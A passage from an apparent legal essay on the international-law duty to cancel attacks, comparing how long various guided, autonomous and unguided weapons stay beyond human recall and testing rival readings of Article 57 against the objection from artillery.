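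The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU- 31/32/38* gives figures for flights of up to 100 seconds. A bus travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time, so it could be out of sight of the target when the crew releases the bomb and beside the target when the bomb lands.

GPS improves accuracy by letting the bomb correct its own drift. The receiver works out the bomb's position by timing signals from several satellites. A computer compares that position with the stored coordinates and moves the fins accordingly. The U.S. Air Force says half the bombs land within five metres of the coordinates.

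GPS satellites broadcast the same signals to every receiver. The signals carry the time and the satellites' positions but nothing about targets, so a bomb whose only receiver is for GPS cannot get new instructions.

Jamming GPS wouldn't cancel the attack either. The bomb would switch to inertial navigation, which estimates its position from its own movements. Half of such bombs would then land within 30 metres of the target instead of within five, so jamming could be worse for people nearby.

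To make such a bomb recallable, engineers would have to add a receiver for commands and software that can act on them. An operator would have to send the command while the bomb was still high enough to glide somewhere harmless. Somebody would also need to have seen the bus, because JDAMs can't detect or avoid civilians, according to an article in The Conversation.

GPS-guided shells and rockets also cannot be called off once fired. The crew of Excalibur, a 155-millimetre shell, enters the target's location with a fuze setter, according to the U.S. Army. Raytheon, which makes the shell, says it reaches 40 kilometres from a gun with a barrel like the M777's. GMLRS, the guided rocket that HIMARS launchers fire, reaches about 70 kilometres. Even at an average of twice the speed of sound, a flight of that length takes more than a minute and a half.

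### Weapons that an operator can steer away

A laser-guided bomb follows laser light reflected from the target. In *The State of Precision Engagement*, Tirpak (2000) explains that a crew member watches a video display and moves the laser spot with a joystick, and the bomb's fins turn to follow it. Another aircraft or a soldier on the ground can also point the laser. Whoever controls the spot can usually change where the bomb lands.

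In a Just Security article, Michael Schmitt and Matthew King define what soldiers call a "shift cold" as redirecting a guided munition in flight, generally to spare civilians or friendly forces who were not expected to be there at launch. Advanced militaries increasingly use the technique, according to *The "Shift Cold" Military Tactic*, a reply to their article that Just Security also published.

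In September 2009 a British Harrier pilot was guiding a Paveway IV bomb towards a vehicle carrying a Taliban leader when the vehicle stopped near some civilians. The pilot steered the bomb into a field, where it hurt nobody, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009). The vehicle sped away, and it took several days to find the leader again and kill him with another bomb. The pilot's rules of engagement put avoiding civilian casualties above everything else, which may be more than the law required.

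A guided bomb loses its ability to steer before impact. It has no engine, so every turn uses up some of the energy it needs for the next one. Tirpak notes that early laser-guided bombs lost this energy quickly because they swung their fins all the way over on every turn. Cloud or smoke can also hide the laser spot that guides the bomb.

Switching off the laser may not be enough to cancel the attack if the weapon also has GPS. Excalibur S, a newer version of the shell, follows GPS until it detects a laser spot, according to Raytheon's *Changing course* (2020). Without one, it presumably flies to the stored coordinates, so an operator who wants to spare the bus would have to shine the laser somewhere safer. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists avoiding casualties by moving the impact point as one use of Excalibur's laser seeker.

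Other weapons send their operator a picture by radio. One is the AGM-130, which the *New York Times* named in its report on the Grdelica bridge. An air force expert told Tirpak that the view from its nose was "like looking through a straw", which may help explain how an operator could fail to notice a train. If the radio link fails, GPS guides the bomb to the target.

### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile with no data link flies much further than a bomb, so it stays beyond recall for much longer. At 900 kilometres an hour, it takes 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres. Saxon (2016) observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that a chain of command has identified, selected and approved the target before launch. The crew of a B-52 bomber carrying the American CALCM can update the target coordinates on the way to the release point but not afterwards. Storm Shadow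 has no link either, though its software can abandon the attack if it doesn't recognise the target.

Some missiles do have a link. The US Navy's SLAM-ER works in much the same way as the AGM-130 and has a maximum range of 93 miles (150 kilometres), according to Tirpak. At the same speed, it would cover that distance in about ten minutes. Recent versions of the Tomahawk have a satellite link through which operators can redirect the missile during a flight that may last more than an hour. The link does little to protect civilians unless somebody is also watching the target, which may be a thousand kilometres from the operator.

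### Weapons that home in by themselves

Many missiles need no guidance from a person after launch because their seekers follow heat or radar reflections. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) point out in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the vast majority of guided munitions only pursue a target that a person has assigned. A soldier locks an anti-tank missile on to a particular tank, fires, and can do nothing more in the seconds before it hits.

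A few missiles choose among the objects they find. Before Brimstone searches an area, its operator has to judge whether civilians or friendly forces are inside it. The missile looks for armoured vehicles and can reportedly use high-resolution radar images to rule out buses and cars. When it is used this way, nobody can intervene after launch.

Missiles that home in on radar emissions are hard to classify. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider how a pilot uses one. The pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires. Some distance away, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody can supervise or recall the missile, and Horowitz acknowledged that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. He classes such missiles as semi-autonomous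 because the pilot had a target in mind, but the pilot can't make sure the missile finds that target and not another radar.

Torpedoes have the same problem for longer, because they are slow. One travelling at 50 knots needs more than six minutes to cover ten kilometres. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report of an expert meeting, describes two models. An operator can redirect the Sea Hake through a cable it trails. The MU90 relies on its own sensors after launch, but its programming keeps it below a set depth, which protects ships on the surface.

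Sensor-fused munitions combine a bomb with small weapons that search for targets. The American CBU-105, which Work describes in the CNAS paper, steers itself to a point above a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find an armoured vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Together they cover an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres. Work argues that putting a human in control of each skeet would require 40 operators. Having one operator who could disarm all of them at once would be more realistic, but that operator would still have only seconds to act after their release.

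The US Defense Department calls the CBU-105 semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles to attack. It seems to be autonomous under the ICRC's definition, since no person selects the individual vehicle that each skeet hits.

### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two well-known loitering munitions. The main difference between them for the duty to cancel is that an operator can call off one but not the other.

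In its brochure *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer IAI describes the radar-hunting Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI lists no abort function. Palladyne AI, which also advertises the weapon, says its missions can last up to nine hours. The last human decision, as Saxon notes, is to launch it, so that decision may be up to nine hours old when the weapon dives.

IAI also describes Harpy as "Fire and Forget". Raytheon's *Precision Guided Extended Range Artillery Projectile*, an early briefing on Excalibur, uses the same label, although a gunner enters Excalibur's exact target. The phrase means only that nobody has to guide the weapon after launch, so it can apply whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

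Harop can stay in the air for as long, but it carries a camera and attacks a wider range of targets, including tanks, command posts and air defences. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) states that a remote operator supervises the weapon and that it "may be aborted if required". Boulanin and Verbruggen report that an operator can stop an attack until a few seconds before impact. The operator can then have the weapon circle again or destroy itself, and some loitering weapons can fly back to base.

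However, Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, in which it works much like Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen think armies reserve this mode for attacks on air defences. The smaller Mini Harpy also has both modes, according to IAI. For these weapons, knowing the model isn't enough to tell whether anyone can stop the attack.

IAI has given conflicting accounts of its weapons. In June 2015 its communications office told Saxon that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" when the weapons acquired targets, but its publicity at the time described Harpies that circled for hours and attacked radars autonomously. The 2025 brochure matches that publicity. IAI also advertises Harop as immune to satellite-navigation jamming, which should keep it on course but does not protect the radio link to its operator.

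Azerbaijan used Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with an operator in control. One was a bus full of volunteers, which Boulanin and Verbruggen count as a military target. Volunteers on their way to fight may well be one. An operator with a camera has at least some chance of telling such a bus from a school bus.

The United States developed a similar weapon, LOCAAS, to hunt for missile launchers over an area of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres). It worked in tests, but Pentagon leaders never put it into service because they worried about mistaken attacks, especially over larger areas and on longer missions. In the CNAS paper, Work says a data link could have solved the problem but would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

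### Guns that someone can switch off

Phalanx is a radar-controlled gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its control system checks whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship on its present path and whether its speed falls within set limits. The gun can fire by itself at anything that meets these criteria. A person turns the system on, watches it and can override it.

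C-RAM, a similar system on land, protects bases from rockets and mortar bombs. Its computer receives the flight paths of civilian aircraft, and rounds that miss their target self-destruct in the air to reduce the danger to people below. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that the commander could deactivate it at any time and that nobody had reported any harm to civilians in eleven years. Another participant doubted that such fast systems leave enough time to intervene. The speaker answered only that C-RAM operates for limited periods.

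The operator controls the gun but not the rounds it has already fired. At 1,000 metres a second, a round takes a second and a half to reach a missile 1.5 kilometres away. But the gun fires a rapid stream of small rounds, so switching it off ends the attack almost at once.

Some defensive weapons fire only once at each threat, and too quickly for a person to intervene. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles shoot at incoming rockets, and Boulanin and Verbruggen cite one that reacts in less than a millisecond. The crew can turn such a system off before the vehicle reaches a crowded street, but cannot veto a shot.

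### Mines

A mine stays in place and the target comes to it. Whoever lays it chooses the place and what will set it off, such as the weight of a vehicle or the sound of a ship. It may explode hours or decades later. Usually the only way to call off a landmine is to go back and clear it. With some mines, however, a soldier keeps watch and decides on each explosion, setting it off by wire.

Participants in the ICRC meeting heard that users couldn't contact the sea mines under discussion after laying them. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active until their batteries run out. The American CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, but did not respond to surface ships. In the CNAS paper, Work thinks the risk of a mistake was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth. That is less true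 now because, as a participant in the ICRC meeting warned, more and more civilian vehicles do scientific and industrial work at sea.

### What each reading would outlaw

In the table below, "lawful" means that the reading puts no special limit on using the weapon, "under conditions" means that it allows only some uses, and "outlawed" means that it forbids every attack with the weapon. The verdicts concern only the duty to cancel, so other rules, including the treaties on mines, may forbid weapons or uses that a reading allows.

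The qualified supervision column uses the version that covers only autonomous weapons and accepts self-deactivation where supervision isn't feasible.

| Weapon | How long it is beyond recall | Strict supervision | Qualified supervision | Feasible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery and mortar shells | Whole flight, up to a minute or more | Outlawed | Lawful | Lawful |
| Unguided bombs | Whole fall, often about half a minute | Outlawed | Lawful | Lawful |
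| GPS-guided bombs, shells and rockets | Whole flight, up to a minute or two | Outlawed | Lawful | Lawful |
| Laser-guided weapons | Last few seconds | Under conditions | Lawful | Lawful |
| Cruise missiles with no data link | Whole flight, up to an hour or more | Outlawed | Lawful | Lawful |
| Cruise missiles with a data link | Last few seconds, if the link holds | Under conditions | Lawful | Lawful |
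| Homing missiles locked on to a chosen target | Whole flight, seconds to minutes | Outlawed | Lawful | Lawful |
| Homing missiles that search an area | Whole flight, seconds to minutes | Outlawed | Under conditions | Lawful |
| Sensor-fused munitions | Whole fall and search | Outlawed | Under conditions | Lawful |
| Harpy | Up to nine hours | Outlawed | Under conditions | Lawful |
| Harop | Last few seconds with an operator, hours without one | Under conditions | Under conditions | Lawful |
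| Phalanx and similar guns | A second or two | Under conditions | Under conditions | Lawful |
| Mines that the target sets off | Hours to decades | Outlawed | Under conditions | Lawful |

Only the strict reading outlaws whole classes of weapons. Every entry in the feasible-action column is the same because that reading doesn't require a weapon to have any particular equipment. It requires people to cancel an attack when feasible, as when a Harop operator sees a school bus through the camera. Jensen would require every autonomous weapon to be able to cancel an attack, which would change some of those entries, probably including Harpy's.

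If the qualified reading applies wherever supervision is feasible, and not just to autonomous weapons, every "lawful" in its column becomes "under conditions". An army could then fire ordinary shells at a depot beside a busy road only if it could not feasibly use a shell it could steer in flight, such as an Excalibur S guided by an observer's laser.

Harpy's users would struggle to meet the qualified reading's conditions. Many loitering weapons destroy themselves if they find no target, which may count as self-deactivation. But supervision may well be feasible, since IAI also sells Harop, which can attack air defences with an operator in control. A commander who chose Harpy would have to explain why Harop would not have worked, perhaps because the enemy was jamming radio links.

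The strict reading would outlaw the howitzer and allow Phalanx, because its only test is whether a person is watching and can stop the attack. An operator can stop Phalanx in a moment, but nobody can stop a shell during its minute in the air. These verdicts seem the wrong way round, since a person picks the howitzer's target, perhaps after watching it for hours, while Phalanx picks its own.

The strict reading permits Phalanx only if it is applied with some leniency. If "until impact" applied to every round, the reading would outlaw Phalanx and every rifle, since nobody can call back a bullet. Supporters of the reading could define the attack as the whole stream of fire, which the Phalanx operator can cut short, but an observer can also cut short a howitzer battery's forty-round attack. To allow Phalanx and still outlaw the howitzer, supporters have to say that a round may be beyond recall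 for a second or two but not for a minute.

Under the strict reading, a weapon's legality does not depend on its accuracy or its danger to civilians. The reading outlaws both a JDAM that lands within five metres of its target and a wartime bomb that missed by a kilometre. It also outlaws CAPTOR in the deep ocean, but allows Harop over a town as long as an operator is watching.

Some of these verdicts apply to a use of a weapon and not to the weapon itself. The strict reading forbids Harop's autonomous mode, but an army could still attack with the same aircraft under an operator's control. For the howitzer, the strict reading forbids attacks with ordinary shells. An army could keep its howitzers and still fire smoke and illumination rounds, but any howitzer attack would require shells like Excalibur S and someone watching the target who could move the laser spot.

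## Does the objection from artillery and GPS-guided bombs defeat the supervision reading?

The strict supervision reading outlaws ordinary shells and GPS-guided bombs because nobody can call them back. Opponents of a supervision requirement argue that this refutes the reading, since armies everywhere use such weapons and hardly anybody thinks using them is illegal in itself. Supporters have several replies, but the ones that succeed support only a weaker claim than the strict reading.

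### Where the objection comes from

In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2014), a group of academics who want limits on military robots, told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva that "meaningful" human control has three minimum conditions. A commander must be fully aware of what is happening in the target area and able to react to any change since the attack was planned. Someone must have time to think about the target and the likely harm. There must also be "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack".

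Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that nobody could stop a projectile after launch until some recent guided weapons were developed. They thought ICRAC's conditions would arguably "outlaw whole classes of weapons dating back to the sling and stone". They said much the same about full awareness of the target area, which soldiers have fought without since at least the invention of the catapult.

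They were criticizing a proposed definition of human control, not an interpretation of Article 57. They objected that states would never adopt a definition that ruled out weapons already in uncontroversial use, including some that make civilian deaths less likely. They also thought a standard that soldiers had hardly ever met could not explain what was new about autonomy. Scharre had made a similar point in a July 2014 article, two months after the Geneva meeting.

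The reply may be slightly unfair to ICRAC, which offered its conditions as a remedy for the limitations of automation. In the same statement, ICRAC said that defensive guns such as Phalanx might be acceptable, partly because people monitor them constantly and can shut them down quickly. If the conditions were meant only for automated weapons, a thrown rock is not a counterexample. But Horowitz and Scharre had some reason to read them more broadly, because many supporters of a ban wanted to require meaningful human control for all weapons.

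They also proposed a standard under which people have effective control over a weapon they can't recall if, before launch, they understand how it will behave, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and consciously decide to launch it.

In 2020 Jensen applied the objection to the duty to cancel, quoting the sentence about the rock in a discussion of Article 57(2)(b). *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly compares a deployed autonomous weapon to a shell in flight and finds it hard to see why a robot would be unlawful where a bomb would be permissible.

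### The objection as a legal argument

As an argument about the duty to cancel, the objection is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving something unacceptable from it:

1. On the strict supervision reading, an attack is lawful only if a human can stop it until impact.
2. Nobody can stop an ordinary shell or a GPS-guided bomb after release.
3. So every attack with these weapons is unlawful.
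4. But states treat many such attacks as lawful.
5. So the strict supervision reading is wrong.

The last step needs a reason why armies' conduct should affect what the law requires, because people can break a law for years without changing it. Most drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit, for example, and the limit stays the same.

It matters because of how lawyers interpret treaties. Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take account of later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". The convention does not formally govern Additional Protocol I, because it covers only treaties concluded after it entered into force in 1980. But international courts apply its rules of interpretation to older treaties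 as customary law.

The test requires the parties to agree that the treaty permits what they are doing, so it isn't enough that they all do it. Silence counts as agreement only if the situation called for a reaction, and somebody would surely have protested if the treaty had abolished artillery. The evidence of agreement on artillery is about as good as such evidence gets. Parties to the protocol buy howitzers, train gunners and publish gunnery manuals without suggesting that any of this is illegal. When governments condemn a bombardment, they complain about where the shells landed and whom they killed, not that nobody could call the shells back.

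The protocol's own text is even stronger evidence. Article 51 forbids an attacker to bombard a town as if several separate military objectives in it were one. That rule would be pointless if Article 57 had already outlawed every shell. The drafters knew about artillery in 1977, and they regulated its use. They could not have had GPS-guided bombs in mind, so the case for those rests more heavily on later practice. But it would be odd for a treaty to allow an unguided bomb and forbid the same bomb fitted with a guidance kit that makes it more accurate.

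This shows that an attacker may use some weapons that nobody can stop, but not that they may use any such weapon anywhere.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) tries to extend the argument from practice, pointing out that armed forces already used autonomous weapons with little criticism and concluding that such weapons are not unlawful as a class. That conclusion seems right, but the practice is weak evidence about whether the law requires supervision. Two of Crootof's own examples, an Israeli patrol vehicle and a South Korean sentry gun, reportedly ran in modes that left the decision to attack with a human. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all the autonomous weapons in use today except mines.

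That fact doesn't help supporters of supervision much either. A navy has reasons apart from the law to want to switch off a gun that might shoot at its own helicopter. The practice doesn't establish a duty unless states supervise these weapons because they think the law obliges them to.

### Does feasibility excuse the gunner but not the commander?

The easiest reply is to add the word "feasible" to the strict reading, as customary law already does. Gunners can't steer an ordinary shell, so if a bus arrives at the target after they fire, they have no feasible way to cancel the attack and don't breach the duty. But a commander whose radar-seeking weapon has no radio can make the same argument.

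Supporters can answer that feasibility depends on what the attacker could practically have used instead. A battery may fire hundreds of shells in a day, each in the air for about a minute. A shell that someone can steer costs far more than an ordinary one, and an army that fired only steerable shells would soon run out. A loitering weapon is already expensive and may fly for hours, so adding a communications link raises its price by a smaller proportion and gives people much longer to use the link.

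This difference is real and doesn't depend on a special rule for autonomous weapons. The same test gives different results for the howitzer and the Harpy because the facts differ.

Horowitz and Scharre would disagree, because they said in 2015 that requirements to abort or retarget a weapon after launch "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare". That claim was too broad even then. In 2009 a British pilot had steered a bomb into a field to avoid civilians, and Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that commanders could redirect some modern weapons.

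But by adding the word "feasible", this reply replaces the strict reading with the qualified one. Where an enemy jams every radio, or a weapon has to work deep underwater, a link may not be feasible, and the commander is then allowed to send the weapon out unsupervised.

### Can the requirement apply only to autonomous weapons?

A supporter of the supervision reading who doesn't want to make exceptions for feasibility could limit the supervision requirement to autonomous weapons. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons whose target a person has chosen, so the requirement would not apply to the howitzer.

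States have been drawing a similar line in UN talks on a possible agreement about autonomous weapons. Sari reports that in 2025 some delegations wanted a narrow definition, to avoid restricting weapons that armies already use lawfully, while others preferred a broad one because they feared loopholes. A June 2026 draft excludes weapons if the people behind the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets".

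That is a sensible way to write a new treaty, since states can make it cover whatever they like, but it doesn't help interpret the old one. The cancellation clause applies to "an attack" and doesn't mention how the weapon finds its target. A lawyer who derives a stricter rule for one class of weapons from that clause has to explain why it requires more of that class, and a definition alone doesn't explain this.

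One possible reason is Sari's point that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has picked it. The proportionality judgement has to wait too, because nobody can weigh the harm of destroying a target against the advantage without knowing what the target is. So when a commander activates a radar-seeking weapon, some of the verification and weighing that a gunner completes before firing still has to be done.

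This explains why autonomous weapons need something extra after activation, but not why it must be a human who can stop the weapon. Sari thinks a machine may sometimes do the remaining verification. It also doesn't make the gunner any more able to cancel an attack. If a bus stops beside the depot while the shell is in the air, the gunner can't stop the shell, even after completing the required checks before firing.

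Even a strict rule limited to autonomous weapons would face a similar objection about mines instead of shells. In 1996, states agreed on conditions for using landmines, which the ICRC says include fencing and monitoring to protect civilians. States would have had no reason to negotiate these conditions if the existing duty to cancel already prohibited every autonomous weapon that a human couldn't stop. Many states later needed another treaty to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

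### What the gunner knows

The best reason for treating artillery differently from autonomous weapons is that the gunner, or whoever gives the gunner orders, knows what the shell is meant to hit, where and when. An officer planning to shell a depot can find out who lives next to it and whether a school bus is due. An officer activating a radar-seeking weapon over a district can't find out the same things about its target, because the weapon hasn't selected one yet.

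Jensen replies that attackers know less than this suggests. Like the F-16 pilot in bad weather, people who fire artillery and most other weapons beyond the line of sight may not have seen the target or checked the intelligence.

That is true of the person who fires the gun, but someone else in the chain of command chose the depot, perhaps after an observer saw ammunition lorries going in. Horowitz and Scharre accept this division of labour, in which nobody needs to know everything about the attack as long as each person answers for their own decision. By contrast, nobody in the chain chooses the particular truck that a radar-seeking weapon attacks.

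A harder case for the supporters is a battery that shells a crossroads at night because enemy lorries probably use it. The gunners know where and when the shells will land, but not what they will hit. It isn't obvious that they are better informed than the user of an autonomous weapon that reliably recognises a certain type of tank, who knows what the weapon will hit but not where or when.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* denies that autonomous weapons differ in kind from artillery. It argues that only people carry out attacks, and that an autonomous weapon, once deployed, executes a process much as a shell follows the path set by the gun. The article is right that neither the weapon nor the shell decides anything. But where a shell lands depends on the barrel, the propellant and the weather, while an autonomous weapon's target depends on what drives into the district that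 afternoon. The article's own test, whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, can take this difference into account. A ten-minute autonomous search of a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships might pass the test more easily than the night-time shelling of the crossroads.

The article also gives an example that is a problem for anyone who would restrict only autonomous weapons. In it, an enemy headquarters in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, and destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms would kill the soldiers, but the attacker expects it to also kill three to five civilians by misidentifying them as soldiers, for example because a cleaner's mop looks like a rifle. The article concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the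 drone.

More civilians would die under a rule that banned the drone because it has no supervisor but allowed the bomb. The example is somewhat favorable to the objection, because the attacker knows in advance how often the drone will go wrong. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of how many civilians would be killed. The example is still a good argument for allowing exceptions, as the qualified supervision reading does.

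But knowing the target doesn't explain everything. A crew that launches a cruise missile with no data link knows which building it will hit and at what minute, but can't act on that knowledge during the hour the missile is in flight.

### How much does the time in flight explain?

Perhaps artillery is acceptable because so little can change in a minute. Crootof makes a similar argument about proportionality: a commander who has considered what might happen between launch and strike can take responsibility for a strike that comes soon after launch, but not for one that comes much later or in unknown territory. Crootof doesn't say how long is too long, and counts the Harpy among the weapons with a limited interval between launch and strike, although it can circle for up to nine hours. Crootof also cites the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who argued that the law needs a new norm requiring a short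 interval, so existing norms presumably don't require one.

A hypothetical example shows how much the time between launch and impact can matter. Suppose there are no civilians near the target at launch, and that groups of them arrive at random, once every two hours on average. If we divide a flight of *t* hours into *n* short slices, the chance of an arrival in any one slice is about *t*/(2*n*), so the chance of no arrival during the flight is about (1 − *t*/(2*n*))ⁿ. As the slices get thinner, this approaches exp(−*t*/2). The chance of at least one arrival is therefore 1 − exp(−*t*/2).

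An arrival matters only if the civilians are still there when the weapon hits. The last column assumes that each group leaves at random, after ten minutes on average.

| Time beyond recall | Example | Chance that civilians arrive before impact | Chance that civilians are present at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Artillery shell | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 seconds | GPS-guided bomb | 1.4% | 1.3% |
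| 90 minutes | Long-range cruise missile with no link | 53% | 8% |
| 6 hours | Loitering weapon with no link | 95% | 8% |

Civilians are about 170 times as likely to arrive during the six-hour flight as during the shell's 40-second flight. If they are refugees who settle in a barn beside the target, they will still be there at impact, so the third column applies. On these assumptions, being able to recall shells would help about once in 180 shots, while being able to recall the loitering weapon would help on almost every flight. The difference in flight time alone can therefore justify requiring a link for the loitering weapon but not for the shell.

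If the civilians are only passing through, flight time explains much less. They are near the target for roughly ten minutes in every two hours, so the chance that someone is there at impact reaches nearly 8% after half an hour and then hardly rises. By then the commander's last look before launch is almost no help in predicting whether civilians will be there, but another five hours in the air adds almost no risk.

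How busy the place is matters as much as the length of the flight. Beside a market where people arrive every two minutes, the chance of an arrival during a shell's 40 seconds is 28%, the same as during a 40-minute flight towards the quieter target in the table. On a hilltop where someone passes once in a hundred hours, the chance is only 6% over six hours. An officer can rely on that low figure if they know the target is the radar on the hilltop, but not if the weapon might strike any radar in the district, because the enemy may have parked one by the market. The gunner's knowledge of the target therefore matters as well as the flight time. The ICRC says that the risk of a change in circumstances grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and how dynamic the situation is.

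The cruise missile remains a problem for anyone who wants to regulate only autonomous weapons. On the table's assumptions, civilians have a 53% chance of arriving during its 90-minute flight, but only an 8% chance of arriving during an autonomous weapon's ten-minute search. If supervision is required because things may change before impact, the case for requiring it is stronger for the cruise missile. Supporters could reply that the missile's planners can study one building and strike when the street is empty. That is a fair reply, but it accepts careful planning as a substitute for supervision, and a commander who sends an autonomous weapon over an empty sea can make the same argument.

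### What if some shelling is unlawful?

Some supporters of the supervision reading accept that it condemns some artillery fire. They point out that plenty of artillery fire is illegal, so this can't make the reading absurd.

The premise is true. In January 2005, the ICTY ruled against Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. Sari notes that the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls; they looked for credible intelligence to support it and found none. In a 2009 appeal by Dragomir Milošević, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal examined who the victims of each incident were and refused to judge attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place.

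On Sari's account, the judges in both cases asked what the attackers had aimed at and what they knew about it. The result did not depend on whether anyone could have recalled the shells. Under a strict supervision rule, firing the same guns would have been unlawful even if the target had been a tank in an empty field.

A rule that makes every unstoppable weapon unlawful would prohibit even attacks that endanger no civilians, as an example Crootof borrows from Michael Schmitt shows. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq fired inaccurate Scud missiles at troops in the desert, where there were no civilians to hit. Schmitt thought that use lawful, although firing the same missiles at a city could be indiscriminate.

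A more modest supporter of the supervision reading might condemn only shelling beside the busy market, where the chance of an arrival was 28%. That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't require the cancellation clause. The officer can foresee this risk before firing, so it already counts in the proportionality judgement and in the choice of weapon.

### Which readings survive?

The objection defeats the strict supervision reading as an account of existing law. Supporters of that reading can't explain why the protocol contains rules on bombardment, and the replies that keep artillery lawful drop the requirement that a human be able to stop every attack until impact. Limiting the strict rule to autonomous weapons doesn't save it as present law, because mines raise the same problem. Supporters can still propose the rule for a new treaty, although Horowitz and Scharre are probably right that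 few states would join one that made them give up their howitzers.

The objection does not defeat the qualified supervision reading. The version that requires supervision wherever it is feasible never implied that ordinary shelling was unlawful, and the differences in cost, time and knowledge explain why it usually requires more of a loitering weapon than of a gun. The objection is stronger against the version that covers only autonomous weapons. That version also allows exceptions, so the objection doesn't refute it, but the line it draws matches the danger to civilians only roughly. It allows a cruise missile to fly for an hour and a half after it can no longer be recalled, yet it imposes conditions on an autonomous weapon that searches for ten minutes at sea.

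The feasible-action reading also survives the objection, since it never required anyone to be able to stop a shell. But the objection doesn't prove that reading correct, as its supporters sometimes claim. The lawfulness of artillery shows that attackers may sometimes use a weapon they can't call back, but not that they may do so when they could easily have used one they can. Gunners seldom have that choice, because most of their shells are the ordinary kind. A commander with two radar-seeking weapons, one with a data link and one without, does have it, and the history of artillery doesn't settle whether that commander may use the one without.

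## What must an attacker do before launch if nobody can intervene afterwards?

A commander who has two radar-seeking weapons, one with a data link and one without, must normally use the one with the link over a populated district. This duty comes from Article 57(2)(a)(ii), the clause on choosing weapons and tactics to minimise civilian harm, rather than from the cancellation clause. It applies before launch, when the commander can still pick either weapon.

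The ICRC's 1987 Commentary, in its discussion of the cancellation clause, says that "even greater caution is required" when attackers can't see their target because of distance or darkness. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) quote this remark in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* and think it supports states that want humans involved while a weapon is applying force. The remark supports at least as well the view that nobody has to watch every attack, because the Commentary assumes that armies will fire at targets they can't see and asks only that they take more care.

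### Must an army use the weapon it can stop?

Lawyers have long argued about whether attackers have a similar duty to use precision-guided weapons near civilians. Quéguiner reports that most writers deny that this duty exists. Danielle Infeld, for instance, wrote after the 1991 Gulf War that the law doesn't regulate which weapon an attacker uses against a particular target, as long as the attack is proportionate.

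But Article 57(2)(a)(ii) applies to proportionate attacks too. An attack that kills two civilians may be proportionate, but if another weapon on hand would have destroyed the same target without killing any civilians, the attacker has not minimised the harm. The Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), which a group of experts adopted by consensus, recognises no specific duty to use precision-guided weapons, but adds that attackers sometimes can't meet their duty to minimise civilian harm without them. Quéguiner takes the stricter view that states need not buy the most precise weapons but must use those they have wherever practically possible.

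A GPS-guided bomb lands within metres of its coordinates, but nobody can call it off after release, so accuracy is different from the ability to stop an attack. Both can spare civilians, though, so the reasoning about precise weapons also applies to a data link that lets someone stop the attack. The ICRC draws this conclusion for autonomous weapons, saying the duty may sometimes oblige an attacker to choose one that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't, or to choose a weapon that isn't autonomous.

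The ICRC holds that an attacker can't use its choice of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. The attacker must therefore judge which precautions are feasible before launch, while every available weapon is still an option. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to the duty to warn civilians. If an autonomous weapon would make an effective warning impossible, perhaps because nobody knows where it will strike, the attacker may have to use another weapon that allows one.

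*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby-traps, supports this way of judging feasibility. Its list of circumstances that bear on which precautions are feasible includes "the availability and feasibility of using alternatives". The list applies only to the weapons that treaty covers, but it would be odd if alternatives mattered for mines and not for missiles.

The ICRC rightly says only that the law "may" require an attacker to use the weapon that someone can stop after launch. That weapon, which needs a communications link, may carry a bigger warhead than the unlinked one or bring its crew within range of enemy guns. An army with ten linked weapons and a hundred unlinked ones may also reasonably keep the linked ones for towns.

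Quéguiner answers two objections to a duty to use precise weapons. The first is that the duty would bind rich armies more strictly than poor ones, when the law should bind both sides equally. Quéguiner replies that the word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on what each side has. The second objection is that states would avoid the duty by no longer developing precise weapons. Quéguiner thinks this unlikely, because armies want accuracy for military reasons.

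That reply is less reassuring about communication links that let an operator call off an attack. They help an army destroy its target less than accuracy does, so it has less military reason to buy them. A duty to use whatever is in the arsenal doesn't require a state to use links it never bought.

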